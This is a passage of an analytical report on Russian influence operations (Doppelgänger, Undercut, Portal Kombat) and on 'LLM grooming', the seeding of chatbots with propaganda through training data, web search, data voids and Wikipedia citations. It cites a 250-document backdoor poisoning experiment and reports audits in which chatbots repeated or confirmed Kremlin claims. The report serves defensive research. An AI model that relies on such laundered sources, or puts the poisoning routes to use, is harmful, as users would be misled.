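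Weak results in the West may matter less to the operators than they seem to. Much of the material first appears on Russian-language Telegram channels, and Atanasova and colleagues concluded in June 2024 that it serves as propaganda for Russians as well as foreigners. A Russian who sees a fake BBC report about Ukrainian corruption may conclude that even the British now admit it. ISD also found that the operation's Telegram audience was mainly Russian-speaking. This qualifies the EEAS's account of the two platforms, because some of the Telegram posts may be meant for people in Russia, not for Eastern Europeans. Measurements of engagement on X would not capture that Russian audience.

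### One bot network, two customers

In 2025 the EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that was boosting videos from both Overload and Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned operation. This was unusual because each operation normally uses its own accounts to repost its content. The EEAS concluded that the network's owners were probably working for hire, boosting any list of posts a customer supplied, regardless of subject.

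The EEAS hasn't published evidence of a contract or payment, so its conclusion rests on how the accounts behaved. It is still the most likely explanation, because companies have sold likes and reposts for years, and two governments running a joint campaign would have little reason to promote such unrelated material. CheckFirst also concluded in 2025 that Overload was using hired networks on X.

If the bots are for hire, their support for both a Russian video and a Chinese one does not show that Moscow and Beijing are cooperating, or even that the two customers know about each other. An analyst who saw only the bots' work on Russian content might class them as Russia-aligned, although their owners may have no loyalty to Russia. The links on the EEAS's network maps need similar caution, because a line between two channels may reflect only a purchase if one of them is a rented bot.

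Evidence about the people who make and send the material is more useful for attribution. Atanasova and colleagues found that someone using a Russian residential internet address logged in to one of the email accounts while it was sending messages in August 2024. One early email was in Russian. The operators also distributed QR codes that apparently came from someone connected with Otri, a Russian marketing agency. Some of these codes carried the branding of VIGINUM, a French agency, and led to its real website.

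Together these clues make it likely that the operators work from Russia, but they don't show who gives the orders. An internet address can also be misleading, because people can route their traffic through someone else's connection. CheckFirst nonetheless calls the operation "Kremlin-backed" in places, which goes further than the technical evidence. In June 2026, EEAS and CCD still described it as "non-attributed".

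Investigators can also trace a hired network's customers and payments, and a platform that shuts the network down may disrupt several operations at once.

### Does exposure help the operators?

If the operators want fact-checkers to write about their videos, every fact-check may help them. A video that only bots have shared has almost no audience until a newspaper explains that it is false. Repetition can also make a claim seem more believable (the illusory truth effect), and some readers will remember the accusation but forget the correction. Atanasova and colleagues also warn that if a fact-checker rates a claim "partially true", the operators can quote the rating as support.

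The celebrity videos received a few hundred likes and shares on TikTok before the platform removed most of them. The Euronews article probably brought the hashtag to many more people. But its readers also learned about the original Cameo clip and how the accounts behaved, so they were better prepared for the next fake of the same kind.

Experience also helps fact-checkers. Those in Southeast Europe became harder to distract because researchers had published the details of how Overload works. Without those reports, each newsroom would have had to discover the pattern for itself.

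The argument against exposure is therefore strongest for single fakes that nobody has noticed, and much weaker for articles about the operation as a whole. CheckFirst similarly warns journalists against reporting on isolated fakes and asks them to describe the wider campaign whenever they mention one. When a video has already reached millions of people, as the USAID video had, not reporting on it protects nobody. There is no measurement of how many people first hear a claim from a fact-check and believe it anyway, and the 250 articles that CheckFirst found show only how much fact-checkers published.

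Journalists can also report a fake to the platform without publishing anything, but the results depend on the platform. By June 2025, Bluesky had acted against most of the operation's accounts, while X had done much less, even though EU law requires it to reduce such risks. The operators were still using X in 2026, when Alliance4Europe found them posting fake news videos about the Swedish elections and tagging Swedish, French and German media. The German broadcaster ZDF reported that they had also begun to invent accusations against little-known state-level politicians. Fewer people know these politicians well enough to spot a false story, and fewer journalists are likely to check it.

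## Doppelgänger, Media Brands and Undercut: the Social Design Agency's operations

Investigators have not established who gives Overload's operators their orders. They know far more about Doppelgänger because they have notes its organiser took at meetings with Kremlin officials, and some of the bills of his company, the Social Design Agency (SDA). SDA is a Moscow public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns. The EEAS also holds it responsible for Media Brands, a group of invented news outlets. In a joint study with the CCD, the EEAS attributes Undercut, which makes short videos, to SDA as well.

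### The company and the evidence against it

Ilya Gambashidze founded both SDA and Struktura, a technology company next door that advertises its experience with bots. Both companies list Russia's parliament and interior ministry among their clients. The EU sanctioned them and Gambashidze in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024.

Sanctions listings state a government's conclusions but give little of the evidence behind them. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) gives much more. In this sworn statement, an FBI agent asks a court for permission to seize 32 web addresses and quotes SDA's own records at length.

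Gambashidze took notes on at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. In several of them, someone he calls "SVK" reviews the company's ideas and gives instructions. The agent identifies SVK, from his initials and role, as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff. In January 2023 Gambashidze wrote, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

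The invoices are even better evidence because they connect the company's money to particular fake articles. SDA had at least 27 invoices for translation work. One, from December 2023, lists six files whose names match articles on copies of the Washington Post and Fox News websites.

The agent only had to show probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. However, according to a relative whom the FBI interviewed, Gambashidze denied the accusations only in part, saying that they were "not completely true".

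In September 2024, the month the affidavit became public, journalists in several European countries also reported on internal SDA files leaked to them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), by researchers at Lund University, uses leaked documents to assess the company's abilities. According to Libero Reporter's *The Kremlin's invisible war* (2025), the researchers had more than 3,000 documents and concluded that Doppelgänger was only one part of a larger system. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research organisation, lists two more projects that the same companies allegedly led, including the fake fact-checking site War on Fakes.

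Company records like these are good evidence of who ordered the work and who did it, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved, because a public relations firm has a strong incentive to impress its client.

### How a cloned news site works

The operators first register a domain that resembles a real outlet's, such as washingtonpost.pm in imitation of washingtonpost.com. They then copy the newspaper's logo and layout, and on some sites its cookie notice. The menu links lead to the real newspaper's website, so a suspicious reader who clicks one finds genuine articles. Only the article itself is false, and the operators publish it under the name and photograph of one of the newspaper's real journalists.

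Anyone who types in just the short address sees a blank page or an error message. The site appears only to people who follow the full link to a particular article, and search engines generally don't list it. This makes the copy harder for the newspaper and researchers to find, but almost nobody will come across it by chance, so the operators have to bring in readers themselves.

They do this partly with fake accounts that pose as local people and post the links in comments. They also bought advertisements. VIGINUM, the French agency, found more than 160 Facebook pages that published over 600 sponsored posts for the campaign between February and July 2023. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes Meta's advertising system as one of the campaign's main tools.

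In a 26-page manual for a campaign aimed at Ukrainians, SDA specified articles of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, each with ten comments and three teasers for social media. Its staff would therefore have written the supposed reader comments before the articles were published.

To reach Europeans, the operators copied outlets such as Der Spiegel and Le Point. The joint EEAS and CCD study reproduces a fake Der Spiegel article claiming that the German government would rather spend money on Ukraine than on Germany. A fake Le Point article accused the French government of covering up Ukrainian corruption. The German article closely follows a theme in SDA's plans. One document set out 43 ideas for propaganda in Germany under three themes, one of which was "The difference between Ukraine and Germany".

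The operators targeted Ukrainians with obozrevatel.st and unian.st, which imitate the popular Ukrainian news sites Obozrevatel and UNIAN. Ukraine blocks the websites of Russian state media, and many Ukrainians would distrust them. The imitations get around the block, and their familiar names get around the distrust unless readers notice the .st ending in the address.

### Doppelgänger in 2025

Doppelgänger's activity was stable or slightly lower in 2025, according to the EEAS. Its operators used fewer look-alike web addresses and, unlike Overload's operators, did not publish more after major events. They also began targeting Hebrew speakers. They kept to their usual methods on X, where their accounts posted cartoons and GIFs that presented aid to Ukraine as a waste of money. The accounts' reposts inflated view counts but produced no genuine engagement.

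The operators also appear to have stopped using Meta's platforms in this way, which probably matters more than the drop in web addresses. Facebook shows advertisements to real people, whom the advertiser can choose by country and interests, while a bot on X may only inflate engagement figures. If the operators have lost their advertisements, their real audience may have shrunk by much more than their output. The EEAS doesn't explain why they stopped, but sanctions and enforcement by Meta are both plausible reasons.

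The operation continues. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) found Doppelgänger and Undercut working in nine languages on four platforms, with thousands of accounts on X alone. *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), by DomainTools, a company that sells data about web addresses, concluded that the operators had built their network more to survive disruption than to attract attention quickly. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published two months later, describes the sites as feeding articles and memes to groups of accounts on Telegram and X. These findings are compatible with the EEAS's, since a network can be durable and still have few readers.

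#### What AI does for Doppelgänger

The operators have used AI for the material around their copies of newspaper websites. Copying the sites doesn't require AI, because anyone can download the code of a public page.

The FBI used a warrant to obtain Meta's records of the campaign's pages and advertisements. Some of the pages had names such as "CNN California". An FBI agent reported the "apparent use" of AI to make images and videos attacking American politicians, but did not name the tools or explain how he recognised their output.

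OpenAI had better evidence, since it can see its customers' requests. It reported in May 2024 that people working for Doppelgänger had used its models to write comments in five languages, translate and edit articles, and turn news stories into Facebook posts. AI was therefore doing some of the work of translators and paid commenters, though SDA was still receiving bills for translation in December 2023.

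### Media Brands

The outlets in Media Brands operate under their own names rather than imitating other media. The most productive, RRN, has changed its name several times but kept its initials. In July 2022, Gambashidze noted that the "Russian" in "Russian Reliable News" had become "Recent", and added that "it's going to work". This change removed the most obvious clue to the outlet's origin. RRN later became Reliable Recent News, and since December 2025 it has used the almost academic-sounding name Researchers and Reporters Network.

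An invented outlet is also harder to remove than a copied one. US prosecutors could use trademark law against the copies of The Washington Post because the operators had copied its logo, but they could not do the same with RRN, which infringes no trademark.

Media Brands has around five websites for readers in Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Turkey, the United States, the Middle East and North Africa. The EEAS says that the sites put quantity before quality, but it estimates that they published about 15 articles a week in 2025, or about three per site. Many local newspapers publish more than that in a day.

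Many of the articles were AI-generated, and others came from people affiliated with the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the university that trains many of Russia's diplomats. The EEAS does not give the share of each or explain how it identified the AI-generated articles.

At this level of output, AI may be saving the work of one or two writers and a translator, but it can't be replacing a large newsroom. The MGIMO authors are real people with an academic affiliation, which a language model can't supply. The sites' videos of interviews with supposed experts serve much the same purpose.

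The operators sometimes published stories that had little to do with their readers. During the election campaigns in Moldova and Armenia, they attacked both countries' leaders in articles for audiences elsewhere. A few items attracted slight interest from real users, but the EEAS found that the overwhelming majority of engagement was fake.

#### Does SDA run Media Brands?

The EEAS says SDA runs Media Brands, but according to the FBI agent, SDA and Struktura made the cloned sites, while ANO Dialog, a Russian organisation led by Vladimir Tabak, created the original brands. The EU sanctioned all three organisations in July 2023, but it held SDA and Struktura responsible for promoting RRN.

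The work may have moved from one contractor to another after the period the FBI investigated, or SDA may have promoted outlets that ANO Dialog had set up. The same articles appeared on the cloned sites and the invented ones, so the organisations must at least have shared material. The disagreement leaves unclear which contractor is responsible for RRN, but it does not weaken the evidence of state direction, because the agent places all three organisations under Kiriyenko's control.

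### Undercut

Undercut has been active since at least December 2023, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Moscow-based company linked to new influence campaign targeting Ukraine and Western allies*. Its operators make short videos and images, many of which imitate major news organisations, and post them directly on social media, so they mostly don't need websites.

Recorded Future (2024) concluded that SDA was "almost certainly" behind Undercut, based on the leaked files, the affidavit and earlier reporting by OpenAI. Undercut spreads many of the same stories as Doppelgänger to the same audiences and uses some similar images, but it has its own accounts and technical infrastructure. This separation helps SDA because a platform that removes one operation's accounts doesn't automatically disrupt the other.

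The operators add trending hashtags to their posts, whether or not they relate to the videos. Someone following a football match or a television show may then come across a video about Ukrainian corruption. DFRLab also found the operations' content on 9gag and America's Best Pics and Videos, two entertainment sites that people visit mostly for jokes and memes. These methods make people more likely to come across Undercut's content by chance than Doppelgänger's.

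The operators targeted Germans with an AI-generated video, with an AI voice-over, about the German government's aid to Ukraine. It claimed that the money fuelled corruption in both countries while German leaders ignored their own citizens' financial troubles. The fake Der Spiegel article made the same comparison between Germany and Ukraine, but viewers didn't have to click on a link to see the video.

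A dedicated group of accounts targeted Poles with accusations that Ukraine was embezzling EU funds. Undercut also exploited the memory of the Volhynia killings. The footnote EEAS and CCD give for this claim leads to an Overload post that imitates Euronews, so readers can't use it to check what Undercut published.

#### How researchers identified the AI voices

Recorded Future tested the voices with a classifier from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, and judged that the videos "very likely" used AI voice-overs, according to ARPU's *AI Voice Generation Used in Russian Influence Campaign*. ElevenLabs designed the classifier to recognise speech from its own products, so a match is more informative than a high score from a general deepfake detector, which has to cover synthetic voices from any source.

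The operators used AI voices in place of native-sounding German, French or Polish narrators. A few of the videos had human narrators with noticeable Russian accents, which shows why the operators wanted a substitute. The AI voices are generic, so no celebrity or professor can complain that theirs was copied.

Better narration doesn't seem to have brought Undercut many viewers. By late 2024, its content had received very limited engagement from its target audience, according to CISO2CISO, a cybersecurity site that summarised Recorded Future's findings. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which examines Doppelgänger and Undercut among other operations, similarly found that AI tools had made production faster and larger in scale, but that quality remained low. Undercut's operators also reposted some of Storm-1516's stories, including one about President Zelenskyy buying a villa in Italy.

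### Did SDA oversell its results?

SDA's records include a document called "Countermeasures by foreign agencies and organizations", which lists 15 publications about Doppelgänger by Meta, The Washington Post, Le Monde and others. SDA took such publications as a sign that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project".

Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies disinformation, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that SDA was misleading its funders. He thought anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost. On this argument, alarmed articles helped the company win its next contract even if no German or French reader believed the original fakes.

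There is also reason to doubt the company's output figures. SDA put out around 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024, according to figures cited by Linna (2025) in a study for Finabel, a European military organisation. That would be about 280,000 comments a day. The company had earlier planned to post 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany together, to supplement its bots. The 2024 rate is about 140 times that target. If the figure is accurate, most of the comments must have been automated. It also does not show how many people read them.

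SDA also kept dashboards that tracked public opinion, and the FBI agent describes them as a way to measure the campaign's effect. Tracking opinion can't by itself show what caused a change. If German support for military aid fell after a rise in energy prices, the dashboards would show the fall whether or not anyone had seen a fake Der Spiegel article. To measure its own contribution, SDA would have needed to compare people who saw its content with similar people who didn't.

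Its clients may not have believed everything they heard. According to a July 2022 note by Gambashidze, Kiriyenko called the work "an impossible task". He also refused to target five countries after the participants had at first persuaded him to. But he didn't cancel the project, and officials may have had their own reasons to report success. According to another of Gambashidze's notes, someone had "reported to the President about the project".

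Low engagement may matter less if the operators are trying to keep their claims in circulation. The EEAS says that the objective of large-scale AI content is "not precision but presence". Repetition may make a claim easier to believe, and a network that survives sanctions and the seizure of its web domains will still be active when an election or a scandal makes people more receptive.

This is a reasonable account of what the operators might want, but presence only matters if real people see the content. Copies that search engines don't list, and whose promotion consists of bots reposting other bots, can run for years without making a claim familiar to anyone. The argument is stronger for paid advertisements and for videos under trending hashtags, because real users are likely to see at least some of them. Doppelgänger seems to have stopped using paid advertisements in 2025.

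Steady output isn't evidence that the strategy works, either, because a contractor paid for articles and comments will keep producing them whether or not anyone reads them. SDA's persistence shows that somebody in Moscow still thinks the work is worth paying for, but SDA itself supplied much of the information behind that judgement. Western institutions also have some influence on that judgement, since a report calling Doppelgänger a grave threat to European democracy is much more useful to SDA in meetings with Kremlin officials than a report that a fake article reached almost nobody.

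## Portal Kombat: mass republishing and the suspected attempt to influence chatbots

Portal Kombat, an automated network also known as the Pravda network, published around 10,000 articles a day in 2025, the EEAS estimates, while the websites of Media Brands together publish about 15 a week. Portal Kombat's operators write almost none of its articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the sites collect other people's material, including that of Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Much of it comes from Telegram channels, and software translates it into dozens of languages.

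InfoRadar (2025), a website of the Romanian defence ministry, reported that the average Portal Kombat site had fewer than 1,000 readers a month. The network's Telegram channels had a few dozen users each, and its X accounts had 23 followers on average. Many researchers therefore suspect that the operators' real aim is to influence chatbots, a practice known as LLM grooming.

### The Ukrainian sites came first

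The part of the network aimed at Ukraine, called ZOV, is older than the sites aimed at the rest of the world, according to the EEAS and CCD. Its name combines three letters Russian troops painted on their vehicles in 2022 and means "call" in Russian. Outlets such as ZOV Kharkiv, ZOV Odesa and ZOV Kyiv present Russian claims as local news, as several other networks do on Telegram.

The CCD mapped 68 ZOV websites, 40 Telegram channels and 40 pages on VKontakte, a Russian social network. They carry content for 23 regions and 17 cities, 40 places in all, so the operators probably opened one channel and one page for each. Ukraine has blocked VKontakte since 2017, so the pages there are more likely to reach people in Russia or the occupied territories than in Kyiv.

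The French agency VIGINUM exposed the wider network in February 2024. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by Yevhen Shevchenko (Danshyna, *Don't ask ChatGPT*, 2025). TigerWeb's role in running the sites does not establish who pays for them, and in June 2026 the EEAS and CCD wrote that there was still no formal attribution.

At the end of 2024 the operators registered 26 new subdomains for countries and regions, including the Basque Country, the Balkans and Republika Srpska (the Serb-majority part of Bosnia and Herzegovina). The EEAS found that these subdomains used themes of autonomy and regional nationalism, but it doubts they reached many people in those communities. The network's African sites repeat the accusations that Ukraine supports terrorism.

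Published figures for the network's size differ because researchers count different parts of it. The EEAS gives 101 websites under one main address. NewsGuard counted 150, including about 40 Russian-language sites named after parts of Ukraine, so the EEAS figure may leave out much of ZOV.

The figures for its output are harder to reconcile. Pulse-Z reports that the research organisation ISD found a rise from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000 in May 2025. That peak is compatible with the EEAS's average of 10,000. But the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, had found more than 20,000 articles in 48 hours by February 2025. The project's often-quoted total of 3.6 million a year seems to be this rate extended over twelve months. Danshyna and others give 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, but at ISD's daily rate the total for that year would be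 about 2.2 million.

### How a claim could reach a chatbot's answers

The two routes for LLM grooming, training data and web search, depend on different conditions.

The training route begins when a program called a crawler saves the network's pages. Developers take text from large collections of saved pages, remove apparent spam and duplicates, and train a model to predict the next word in what remains. A false claim about Ukraine would affect the model only if the crawler found it, it passed the developers' filters, and it appeared often enough, compared with text that contradicts it, to change the model's predictions. The effect would also have to survive later training, in which developers teach the model to give accurate answers.

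DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides evidence for the first of these steps. It found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, and signs that language models had taken in some of the content. Presence in the archive shows that the text was available for training, but not that it changed any answers.

Mass republishing may help the operators less than its volume suggests, because developers can easily detect and discard identical copies. Translations are harder to match. The network could have more influence in languages with little text online. A few thousand articles could make up a noticeable share of the Basque pages about Ukraine, but not of the English ones.

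DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. This shows that an attacker doesn't always need to control a large share of the training data. But the researchers trained the model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, which no other text contradicted, whereas a great deal of reporting contradicts the claim that Ukraine sells Western weapons to criminals.

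Web search is a much faster route. The chatbot turns a user's question into a search query, gets a list of pages from a search engine, and bases its answer on some of them. An article published in the morning can affect an answer the same afternoon, but only if somebody asks a relevant question, the search engine has indexed the page and ranks it highly for that query, and the chatbot accepts it as a source.

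The remedies also differ. A company can block the network's domains from its chatbot's search results at any time. If the text has already influenced a model's training, blocking the domains won't undo that, and the company may have to retrain the model.

### Are chatbots the intended audience?

The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which studied 108 new domains and subdomains in the network. The study concluded that the operators appeared to have built the network to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. The sites were largely identical, automated and barely read, which makes little sense if they were meant to persuade visitors.

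Low readership is only moderate evidence that the operators intended to influence chatbots. Automated sites cost so little that an operator could keep them running in the hope of attracting a few readers, or because a client pays by the article. InfoRadar mentions another possible aim, to raise the articles' ranking in ordinary search results. The design of ZOV also suggests that its operators wanted human readers, at least at first, since a VKontakte page about Kharkiv is a way to reach people rather than language models.

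The EEAS only suspects the network of LLM grooming, but Kaja Kallas, in the foreword to the March report, and EUvsDisinfo both treat it as established fact. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network intends to influence models, but describes its own findings as early evidence.

Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelgänger, provide much more direct evidence of such a plan. They describe "Project 2026", a network of imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence both people and chatbots (Baker and Bengani, 2026, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*). Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from 2023 to 2026, and some of the planned reference sites were for Armenia (Zaikova, *Bloomberg*). At least one sanctioned Russian contractor therefore wants to influence language models, which makes a similar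 aim more plausible for Portal Kombat. However, the documents concern a different operator, one with a record of promising its clients a lot.

### NewsGuard's one in three

Researchers were testing chatbots on Russian claims about the war before anyone spoke of LLM grooming. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) tested search-connected chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity in October 2023 and again in May 2024. NewsGuard's March 2025 audit attracted far more attention because it linked false answers to one network.

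NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok. It used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to the text in the AI Incident Database. It asked each chatbot about each story in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the story was true, and while posing as someone who wanted help spreading it. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false story.

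The figure measures how chatbots respond to questions about these 15 stories. Headlines often wrongly implied that it was the share of all answers about Ukraine that contain Russian propaganda. The figure also can't show that the network caused the false answers, because the network's sites republish stories that already exist elsewhere. A chatbot that repeats one may have found it on RT, on Telegram or in a Western blog.

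NewsGuard ran a broader test in August 2025, using false claims about the news in general. The ten chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Part of the increase may come from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse, often with the help of web search. Because the test was not limited to Portal Kombat's stories, the increase can't be attributed to the network.

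### Gaps in the available information

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) made the most direct challenge to NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its scoring rules, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had identified it as disinformation.

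In their own test in April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, in English, and required a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Only four answers used a link to the network to support a false claim.

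The two problems mostly affected different chatbots. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but it never cited the network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network. Judged by citations alone, Gemini would have looked like one of the safest chatbots in the study, although it was the most likely to agree with a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They compared three kinds of question:

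| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Five on obscure claims | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

The network's links appeared only when the question closely matched a story that few other sites had covered. If the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its links should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that users are unlikely to see such links in normal use, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected topic.

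This is good evidence against the idea that the network has contaminated chatbots' answers about Ukraine as a whole. It is weaker evidence against LLM grooming through web search, because data voids are where mass publishing would be expected to work. An operator who publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many of these voids without looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one copies everything. That is a fair point about the operators' intention, but users can receive false answers whether or not the operators meant to exploit data voids.

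Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited the network without using it to support a false claim, only one warned that the site was a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a Russian propaganda site the same standing as a newspaper.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested language models on data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media don't cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them.

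One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. In one answer, Mistral answered yes without qualification. Asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, ranging from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating it as fact.

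GDI's 70% figure includes answers that repeated a claim but added a warning, so it isn't the rate at which the models misled people. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%. These rates are still high, but GDI had chosen questions on which the models were likely to find little except Russian sources.

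### Questions in Russian

The language of a question can affect which sources a chatbot uses more than the subject does. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, covers 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, collected from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and the AI summaries in Google Search. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

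Portal Kombat accounted for only 1% of those hostile citations. Nearly all the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation. A simpler explanation is that Russian-language queries bring up Russian-language pages, and the Russian state controls many of their largest publishers.

The answers were generally factual, although they rarely labelled state-owned sources as such. The share of hostile sources didn't rise as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blamed the way chatbots select sources more than a coordinated campaign. The rate was 20.9% in Russian-language answers about the Swedish election of the same year.

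The study concerned elections in Latvia and Sweden, not the war, but it is relevant to Ukraine, where many people read Russian. If the same pattern holds there, a Ukrainian who asks a chatbot in Russian about the news is much more likely to receive a link to TASS than to ZOV. Answers in Ukrainian still need to be tested, since Alyukov and colleagues asked only in English, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used Russian, English and Latvian.

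ISD put questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state. The rate was higher for questions biased in Russia's favour, and for those about Ukrainian conscription or perceptions of NATO. ISD said it couldn't judge whether LLM grooming was happening on a large scale because it had too little access to data. As in Latvia, much of the problem came from known state sources, many of them under EU sanctions.

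### Why the results range from 5% to 70%

The largest test had one of the most reassuring results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the study, which the two published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in December 2026. They used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions based on propaganda agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

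Demos, a British research organisation, found a higher rate when it tested claims from the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice. Of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or reinforced the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the claims without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. In one case, Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the Foundation as its source.

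| Test | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 of the network's false stories | Repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 Russian claims, some widely debunked | Supported the claim | 5% |
| ISD | The war, sometimes with a pro-Russian bias | Cited a Russian state source | Almost 20% |
| Demos | Claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice | Supported or reinforced the claim | About 17% |
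| GDI | Claims without mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election, in Russian | Cited a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda about Ukraine | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the range comes from the choice of questions. GDI looked for topics on which chatbots were likely to fail, which is useful to developers fixing the problem. Greene and Shapiro drew a much wider sample, so their figure is a better guide to how models handle Russian claims in general. Neither figure measures the risk to an average user, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask about subjects like Volnoye. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would help to estimate that risk.

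The scoring method affects the results almost as much. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian claim, named its source and said that independent confirmation was missing. GDI counted this as repeating the claim. Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted it as support, since Claude didn't confirm the claim. A study of citations would have recorded a Russian state source if the answer linked to one, whatever Claude said about it.

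ISD found that leading questions also raise the rates. Such questions are reasonable to test, because people who already believe a rumour are likely to ask about it that way. But a study that mixes leading and neutral questions should report the results separately, since otherwise its overall rate depends on how many of each it includes.

Audit results also depend partly on chance, because a chatbot can judge the same claim differently when asked again. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Gemini's verdict on the same claim differed in 17% of comparisons between repeated answers, while the figure for the other chatbots was only 3–4%. An audit that asks each question once can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Greene and Shapiro reduced this problem by collecting 90,000 answers, an average of about three for each question and model.

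Several newer models have also succeeded the chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov et al. tested in spring 2025, so a lower rate in 2026 could reflect better models as well as better methods. Greene and Shapiro's results deserve the most weight in assessing the current risk. They found models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources far more often. When the models gave the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

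### Wikipedia and Community Notes

The network's articles can also reach chatbots through trusted websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia articles often cited the network's domains as sources. Community Notes on X, the short corrections that users write for misleading posts, often cited them too.

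Wikipedia matters here because developers commonly train models on it and chatbots often consult it. If an editor cites one of the network's articles for a claim, that claim enters a text that few developers would filter out. A crawler following links from Wikipedia may also find the original article. This is a form of information laundering, but the editor need not be part of the operation. An editor looking for a source on a minor event may choose the first result that seems to be a news site.

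The network republishes accurate news along with propaganda, so a Wikipedia sentence that cites it may be true and need only a better source. Wikipedia's editors can see every change and block a domain from the whole site, while outsiders can't inspect most AI companies' training data.

### What developers have done

Few AI companies have published details of how they deal with the network. One published account is *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages. The model's developers removed text from domains under EU sanctions, in which they include the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language data by topic. They believed they were the first to use this approach in training a language model.

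Blocking known domains is fairly safe when the sites publish almost nothing original. Filtering by topic is riskier because it can also remove independent Russian journalism about the same events, which would leave the model with fewer reliable sources in Russian. Domain lists need constant updating because the operators can register new addresses cheaply.

Greene and Shapiro's results suggest that excluding Kremlin domains from web search is practical. Gemini did not cite these domains in their test, although they don't say whether Google had deliberately blocked the sites. Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. No model did best on all three measures, so each company could learn from its competitors.

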